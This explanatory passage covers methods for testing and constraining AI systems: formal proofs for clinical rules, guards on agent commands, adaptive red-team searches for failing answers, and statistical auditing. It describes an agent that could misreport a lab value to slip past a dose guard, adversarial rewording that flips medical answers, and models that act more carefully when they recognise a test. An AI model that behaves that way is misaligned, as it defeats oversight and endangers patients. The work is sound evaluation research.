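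| Method | Violations found, out of 612 | False alarms, out of 220 | Average time per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver (Z3) | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| Random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

Random tests missed violations that occur only when many conditions coincide, or only after a particular sequence of visits. If a violation requires 12 yes-or-no conditions to coincide, a random input has a 1 in 4,096 chance of triggering it, so 1,000 tests miss it 78 percent of the time.

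GPT-5.5 and the solver both found all 612 violations. By the rule of three, this suggests that GPT-5.5 misses fewer than about 0.5 percent of violations in similar rule sets. The solver's verdict on a given rule set, by contrast, is a proof, provided that the solver and the program that encodes the rules have no bugs. During the study, the researchers found and fixed one bug that had briefly caused the verifier to report timeouts as proofs.

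The solver can also catch errors made in copying rules from a medical guideline. One guideline calls for urgent treatment in pregnancy if either of two blood-pressure readings reaches a severe level. The researchers wrote a version that required both, and the solver produced an example of a patient with one severe reading who would go untreated. It caught the error because the researchers had stated the safety property separately. If they had made the same mistake in the property, the solver would have classified the faulty rules as safe.

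None of these tests involved free-text answers. To check a chatbot's advice against proved rules, a hospital would still have to translate the advice correctly.

### Limiting what the model can do

A language model that acts through software, often called an agent, sends its actions as structured commands, such as "buy 500 shares". A small program can check each command before it takes effect, without anyone having to translate free text.

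The vancomycin proof covers doses from any source, as long as each one meets the proof's condition. With the constants from that example and 12 mg/L already in the blood, the program that enforces this condition would allow 500 mg and refuse 600 mg. It would also refuse any dose less than 2.6 hours after the previous one. The proof would then hold for a language model of any size, and the developer could retrain the model without redoing the proof. Similarly, the order check from the Knight Capital example would stop a trading agent from buying more shares than the customer ordered.

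*LEANGUARD* applies this idea to agents in general. It uses Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq, to prove that a program correctly decides whether each command is allowed. The decision depends on the policy, the current state of the system and the agent's earlier actions. The earlier actions matter because a limit of 1,000 shares per order would not stop an agent from placing 100 such orders.

The guarantee depends on reliable inputs. If the agent could report the patient's concentration itself, it might report 2 mg/L instead of 12. The program would then allow a dose of about 1,160 mg, which would raise the concentration well above the limit of 20 mg/L. The program therefore has to get the concentration directly from the laboratory system.

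Any guarantee also depends on the policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to turn an agent's written instructions into access rules. An ordinary program checks the rules for faults such as contradictions, and a separate engine enforces the rules. But another language model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the instructions, and that judgement is not guaranteed to be correct.

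People find this judgement hard too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a user study of cloud access policies in which accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change was only 39 percent. Accuracy rose to 93 percent when participants had a tool that describes in readable form exactly which requests a policy allows.

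A limit on actions cannot ensure that an allowed action is good. Refusing an action can also cause harm, for example if a patient needs insulin and the program blocks every dose the agent proposes. Someone has to decide what happens after a refusal, such as giving a standard dose or calling a nurse.

The limit also applies only to actions that go through the program. If a chatbot tells a patient to take twice the usual dose at home, the program has no command to block. Developers still depend on filters, checks on answers, and testing for such advice.

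### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of safety for AI systems as a whole. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. In the vancomycin proof, the equations for the body are the world model, the limit on the concentration is the safety specification, and Marabou and Rocq together are the verifier.

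Critics such as Andrew Dickson answer that nobody can model the physical world well enough, so the proofs would hold only for the model. The vancomycin case supports them, because its equations assume that a swallowed dose reaches the blood, although hardly any of it does. Checking the proof would not reveal this error.

Supporters can reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For a 70 kg patient, the drug's volume in the body is between 21 and 30 litres. In the earlier example, the largest safe dose would be about 217 mg at 21 litres and 310 mg at 30. A proof that covers the whole range has to use 217 mg, which is less than some patients could safely take. Allowing for errors in the blood test and differences in elimination would lower the dose further. With enough uncertainty, the only provably safe dose would be close to zero.

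Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a model broad enough to include reality still allows the system to do anything useful. The answer varies by task. The share counts in a broker's router exist inside a computer, so a model of them can be almost exact. A model of a patient is much rougher. The critics' case is strongest for a chatbot that advises millions of people, because the world model would have to predict what they do with the advice. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* adopts the three-part design only for finite sets of clinical rules and makes "no claim of provably safe artificial intelligence".

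Another reason for doubt was that proofs required a great deal of expert labour, but AI is now removing much of it. In *LARK* (2026), AI agents write Lean proofs that programs for graphics processors compute what they should. Without human help, the model GLM 5.3 proved 9 or 10 of 12 programs correct, depending on the programming language, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 proved every program in a second group. The system also certified nine correct programs from real use and rejected another with a timing error. The cost per proof is falling as the models improve.

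Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because Lean checks every step. *Position* (2026) makes the same point about systems in which a language model both translates a problem and proposes a solution. The guarantee holds for the formal statement as long as a sound checker makes the final decision to accept a solution, but the result is only probably correct if another language model makes that decision.

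Verifying order routers, dose limits and clinical rules becomes more practical when proofs are easier to produce. But the programs in *LARK* have an unusually clear specification, since each should produce the result of a stated calculation. The researchers still had to write and test a specification for each task, and they relied on their model of the hardware being right for the proofs to hold.

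AI can also help write specifications. Vatsa and colleagues found in 2025 that language models explained access policies fluently but could not reason about them precisely enough to be reliable. GPT-5.5's results on the clinical rules suggest that newer models are better at this kind of reasoning. But even if a model can translate a dosing policy perfectly, someone must first choose the policy, including how much risk of kidney damage to accept to treat an infection.

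## Language models: adaptive search for failing answers

Several research groups test chatbots' free-text advice with searches that resemble AST but change the wording of a question instead of the disturbances in a simulation.

### Turning a question into something a search can change

A search can vary the force on an aircraft by raising or lowering a number, but it can't vary a sentence that way. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes each question by a list of features. Content features state what the user wants, style features state how politely or informally they ask, and perturbations add errors such as missing words or fillers like "hm". For an in-car assistant, one list might be "restaurant, Italian, rated at least 4, polite, no errors".

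A language model turns the list into a sentence, the assistant answers, and a second language model, the judge, scores the answer. The score serves the same purpose as the miss distance in AST, since a partly suitable answer scores lower than a perfect one.

STELLAR improves its questions by imitating evolution. It starts with 20 random lists of features, favours those that led to the worst answers, swaps features between them, changes a few at random, and repeats. If slang lowers the score of one question and a missing word lowers the score of another, a later question may combine the two. The in-car test has about 11.7 million combinations of features, so trying them all at five seconds each would take nearly two years.

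STELLAR does not consider how likely a question is, a quantity that is hard to define. Multiplying a language model's probabilities for each token gives the probability that the model would write the text, not that a patient would. This product also falls with every extra token. If each token has a probability of 0.1 in a 10-token question and 0.2 in a 20-token question, the short question is nearly 10,000 times as likely as the long one. Perplexity, a common measure of how surprising a text is, corrects for length by averaging over the tokens. It is 10 for the short question and 5 for the long one, so the long question is more natural by this measure.

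A question with low perplexity is fluent, but people may rarely ask it. A developer with records of real conversations could instead count how often users write in slang or leave out words, and use those frequencies to rank failures. The developer would also have to count how often the two occur together, because people who write in slang may also leave out more words.

### How much a search improves on random questions

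Sorokin and colleagues tested STELLAR on six language models, using malicious or unsafe requests, and on two in-car assistants that recommend places such as restaurants. Three of the four researchers worked at BMW, which supplied one of the assistants. Neither test was about medicine or finance. With the same time limit, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as random questioning and other existing methods, and at most 4.3 times as many.

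A test method can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures on the safety questions, random testing of the small model Mistral 7B covered 92 percent of the groups and STELLAR covered 82 percent. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were harder to find, STELLAR covered 98 percent and random testing 96 percent.

In a follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) also reward questions that differ from those that have already caused failures. In more than a million tests, this version found fewer failures than a search without that reward, but more kinds of failure. Developers who want to fix different faults would probably prefer it.

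Even reordering existing questions can help find failures sooner. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) repeatedly pick the question least similar to those already tried. They tested this on 46 sets of questions, including arithmetic and logic problems. Compared with random order, one measure of similarity raised a score for finding failures early by 7.24 percent on average and by up to 34.3 percent. But on one set of logic problems, the score fell from 49.9 to 35.6.

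### Tree search over questions and sensor readings

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, as Lee and colleagues did for ACAS X, but each branch is a question instead of a random seed. A question scores higher the more often its variants have caused errors. The program writes a new question by either moving to a new topic or changing details of an existing question. Afterwards it groups the failures by topic and type of mistake.

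On the small model Llama 3.1 8B, 71 to 90 percent of ProbeLLM's questions caused errors, depending on the benchmark it started from. The range was 38 to 67 percent for AutoDetect and 35 to 46 percent for PAIR, two earlier automated methods. The tests were general, covering knowledge, reasoning and programming.

Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with fixed benchmarks. Multiplying the number of groups by their average size gives the number of failures in each comparison:

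| Model | Fixed benchmarks | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 121 failures in 4 groups | 108 failures in 10 groups |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 241 failures in 4 groups | 239 failures in 19 groups |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 228 failures in 2 groups | 149 failures in 11 groups |
| Ministral 14B | 150 failures in 6 groups | 191 failures in 18 groups |

ProbeLLM's failures fall into more groups even where it finds fewer failures. This may be partly due to how it writes questions, because close variants of one question easily form a small group of their own.

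In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) apply AST by name to language models that drive a simulated car. They freeze the simulation at one moment and change what the model is told. The search can hide the readings for position, speed, acceleration or lane, add noise, shuffle the details, remove worked examples, or ask for a cautious or aggressive style. At least one type of reading must remain, which leaves 240 combinations.

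The search prompts the model for an action five times per combination. In the main experiments, combinations score higher the more the five answers differ, so the search looks for inconsistent behaviour, which may or may not be dangerous. Another version scores combinations by how badly the chosen actions turn out.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared searches of about 60 combinations with searches of the whole space. Across three small models, 45 to 46 percent of the combinations in the full searches led to more than two different actions, compared with 43 to 47 percent in the partial searches. In a random sample of 60 combinations, the expected share would also be about 45 percent. The partial searches saved three quarters of the work, but by this measure they were no better than random choice at finding unstable combinations.

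The reward also leaves out the likelihood of each change, although Chakraborty and colleagues note that one could add a penalty for unlikely sensor failures. They also describe ASTPrompter, an AST method for finding low-perplexity prompts that lead to toxic replies. ASTPrompter needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Medical and banking assistants

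Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, tested how easily a program could make language models change correct medical answers. They took 100 exam questions that each model had answered correctly. The program could change a question in six ways, such as adding a distracting story, hinting at a wrong answer, inserting an impossible measurement, or asking which treatment is *not* suitable. Over up to five rounds, it used the model's earlier answers to choose the next change. About 94 percent of the answers became wrong.

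This figure counts a question as failed if any round succeeds. If each round independently had a 43 percent chance of success, 94 percent of the questions would fail within five rounds. Some changes also alter the correct answer, so a failure can mean that the model misread a trick question, not that it would give a patient different advice.

A second test used 192 open-ended health questions, for which physicians had written criteria such as "refer to the emergency department". The program tried to make the six best models violate criteria they had met at first, and succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

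A language model judged the open-ended answers. Physicians checked a sample of 197 verdicts and agreed with 189. In a separate test of whether models protect patients' privacy, the judge's verdicts matched those of physicians in 186 of 200 cases.

Physicians can also check the questions. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), 160 physicians reviewed test items over two months. At least two clinicians examined any item the model failed five times, and items on which the experts could not agree were rewritten or dropped. The question set was fixed, but adaptive tests need the same precaution because a question the model keeps failing may itself be flawed.

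In finance, *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) uses automated attackers to test whether assistants follow compliance rules over several turns, for instance when someone poses as an internal auditor. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) finds that longer adaptive conversations make harmful disclosures more likely and more severe. Testing with single questions can therefore make an assistant look safer than it is.

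Company rules are easier to test than general advice because each rule separates allowed requests from forbidden ones. *AdaT2* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banking assistant that may raise a card's cash limit only after the customer correctly gives two of four personal details, so one test gives two details and another gives only one. The paper's program infers such rules from the assistant's replies, writes tests for them, and learns which kinds of change to try next.

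To measure how well the tests find faults, Lin and colleagues planted eight in an airline assistant and eight in a retail assistant. AdaT2 found all eight airline faults and four of the retail faults. An earlier method, AgentEval, found five airline faults and two retail faults, but it used fewer than a third as many tests, so the number of tests may explain part of the difference. Language models, not compliance staff, judged the replies.

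### Asking the same question many times

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer a question well once and dangerously the next time. Suppose it has a 0.2 percent chance of giving a dangerous answer. One trial looks clean 99.8 percent of the time. But if 500 people ask the question, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

By the rule of three, a tester would need about 1,500 answers with no failures to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.2 percent.

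In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on about 225 safety prompts. In three tries, 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs produced no failures. Repeating prompts up to 100 times exposed occasional failures on prompts that had seemed safe. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

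These three tries used a temperature of 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely token. The answers should then be identical across runs, but small rounding differences can still change them. In a first experiment with one small model, 5.5 percent of answers failed at temperature 0 and 7.6 percent at temperature 1.

Three tries per prompt give the correct share of failures on average, so Broadwater's conclusion that a few tries per prompt systematically underestimate the risk is too strong for an average over many prompts. But three tries tend to miss the prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt that fails 5 percent of the time has an 86 percent chance of passing all three tries, but less than a 1 percent chance of passing all 100 in a longer test.

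Repeated sampling also helps locate the problem. An average failure rate of 0.2 percent could mean that the model fails every question once in 500 tries, or that it fails one question in 500 every time. Developers could directly correct the answer to a question that always fails, but occasional failures across all questions would need a broader change.

### From found failures to a valid claim

The share of failures in an adaptive search does not measure how often a model fails in use. Suppose 2 percent of users write in slang, and an assistant fails on half of their questions but on only 0.1 percent of other users' questions. Its true failure rate is about 1.1 percent. If a search finds this weakness and uses 90 percent of its tests on slang, the assistant will fail about 45 percent of the tests.

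Importance sampling could correct for this if the tester knew how likely the search was to choose each question. An evolutionary search does not provide those probabilities, because each choice depends on all the earlier answers. Stopping when the results look convincing is also a problem, because a tester who runs an ordinary significance test after every answer will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong.

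*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by instead testing whether the system has a weak spot. A weak spot is a group of inputs that makes up at least a specified share of use and on which accuracy is below a specified threshold.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the threshold is 90 percent. The tester starts with $1, chooses a group, and bets that its accuracy is only 60 percent. Each answer multiplies the money by its probability at 60 percent accuracy divided by its probability at 90 percent:

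- A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.4/0.1, or 4.
- A right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds.

If the group's accuracy is exactly 90 percent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. If the accuracy is higher, the average is below 1. Therefore, if the system has no weak spot, the tester cannot expect to make money, whichever group they choose next and whenever they stop, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Four wrong answers out of ten would bring the total to about $22.50, so the tester could report a weak spot with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

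The tester has to choose the group before seeing the answer, then draw a question from it at random. A search that writes the most damaging question it can find breaks this condition. But its results can suggest a group, such as questions in slang, and the tester can then draw real questions from that group for the bets. The group also has to be common enough. Zhou and colleagues required it to make up at least 5 percent of the inputs in their experiments, so the slang users in the example would be too few.

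To pass the system, the tester must win a second series of bets, which begins after a set number of tests. These bets are that accuracy is above the threshold in the groups the search has ranked as weakest. With a bet on 95 percent accuracy, it takes 56 right answers in a row to reach $20. Success means that this search has not settled on a weak spot, but a poor search can miss one. In simulations with a planted weak spot, tests that used a fixed search plan often passed the faulty system. A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the search would eventually find any weak spot that exists.

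Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a program that uses a language model to extract information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. The overall rate would have passed the 83 percent threshold. The adaptive search concentrated on the weak categories, although it was not given each question's category. Combined with the best betting rule, it detected the problem more often and with fewer answers than the other methods, except for one that was given some weak categories in advance.

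### When the judge is wrong

People annotated the clinical notes, but most adaptive searches need far more judgments than people can make. An automatic judge makes mistakes, which matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge flags 90 percent of bad answers and 5 percent of good ones. If 1 percent of all answers are bad, the judge flags 5.85 percent of all answers, and only about 15 percent of those it flags are bad.

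For randomly chosen answers, one can correct the total:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 1 percent. Pan and colleagues use a similar correction to estimate how often models make false medical claims, because their detector was only 81.9 percent accurate.

An adaptive search undermines the correction because it looks for low scores, whether or not they are right. If the judge often mislabels slang as rude, the search will produce more and more slang. STELLAR's judge had F1 scores of 0.79 on safety questions and 0.71 on navigation. F1 combines false alarms and missed failures, and a perfect judge scores 1. Random testing used the same judge but did not steer towards its errors, so false alarms may account for some of STELLAR's advantage.

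The betting method has the same weakness. In a group with 92 percent accuracy, the judge in the example would approve only about 88 percent of answers. With enough answers and a suitable bet, the method would wrongly flag the group as less than 90 percent accurate.

ProbeLLM reduces the problem by asking only questions with a definite answer, which it checks with web searches and code. Few questions about treatment or investments have such an answer. For the rest, experts should check a random sample of the failures that the search reports, because a judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on the unusual ones a search produces.

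### When a model recognises a test

All of these methods assume that a model answers test questions as it would real ones. Exam formats, invented patients and long series of reworded questions can reveal that a question is a test, and a model that recognises this may answer more carefully. Suppose a model fails in 2 percent of real conversations but in only 0.1 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests, the measured failure rate will be 0.29 percent, about a seventh of the true rate, and running more tests will not correct the error.

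Pan and colleagues offer indirect evidence that a question's format affects how models answer. They report that biased hints, such as a senior doctor's opinion, changed answers in 81 percent of clinical scenarios but were ineffective on exam questions, and suggest that models may have learned to ignore such hints in exams. However, another passage in the paper describes the hints as highly effective on exam questions too. Even a clear difference would show only that the models know the exam format, not that they realise someone is testing them.

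Developers can make tests harder to recognise by starting from real conversations, with patients' details removed, and changing only a few words. They can also have experts review a random sample of answers from actual use. If the model fails more often in that sample than on the same kinds of test question, the test results are too optimistic, whether or not the model recognised the tests.
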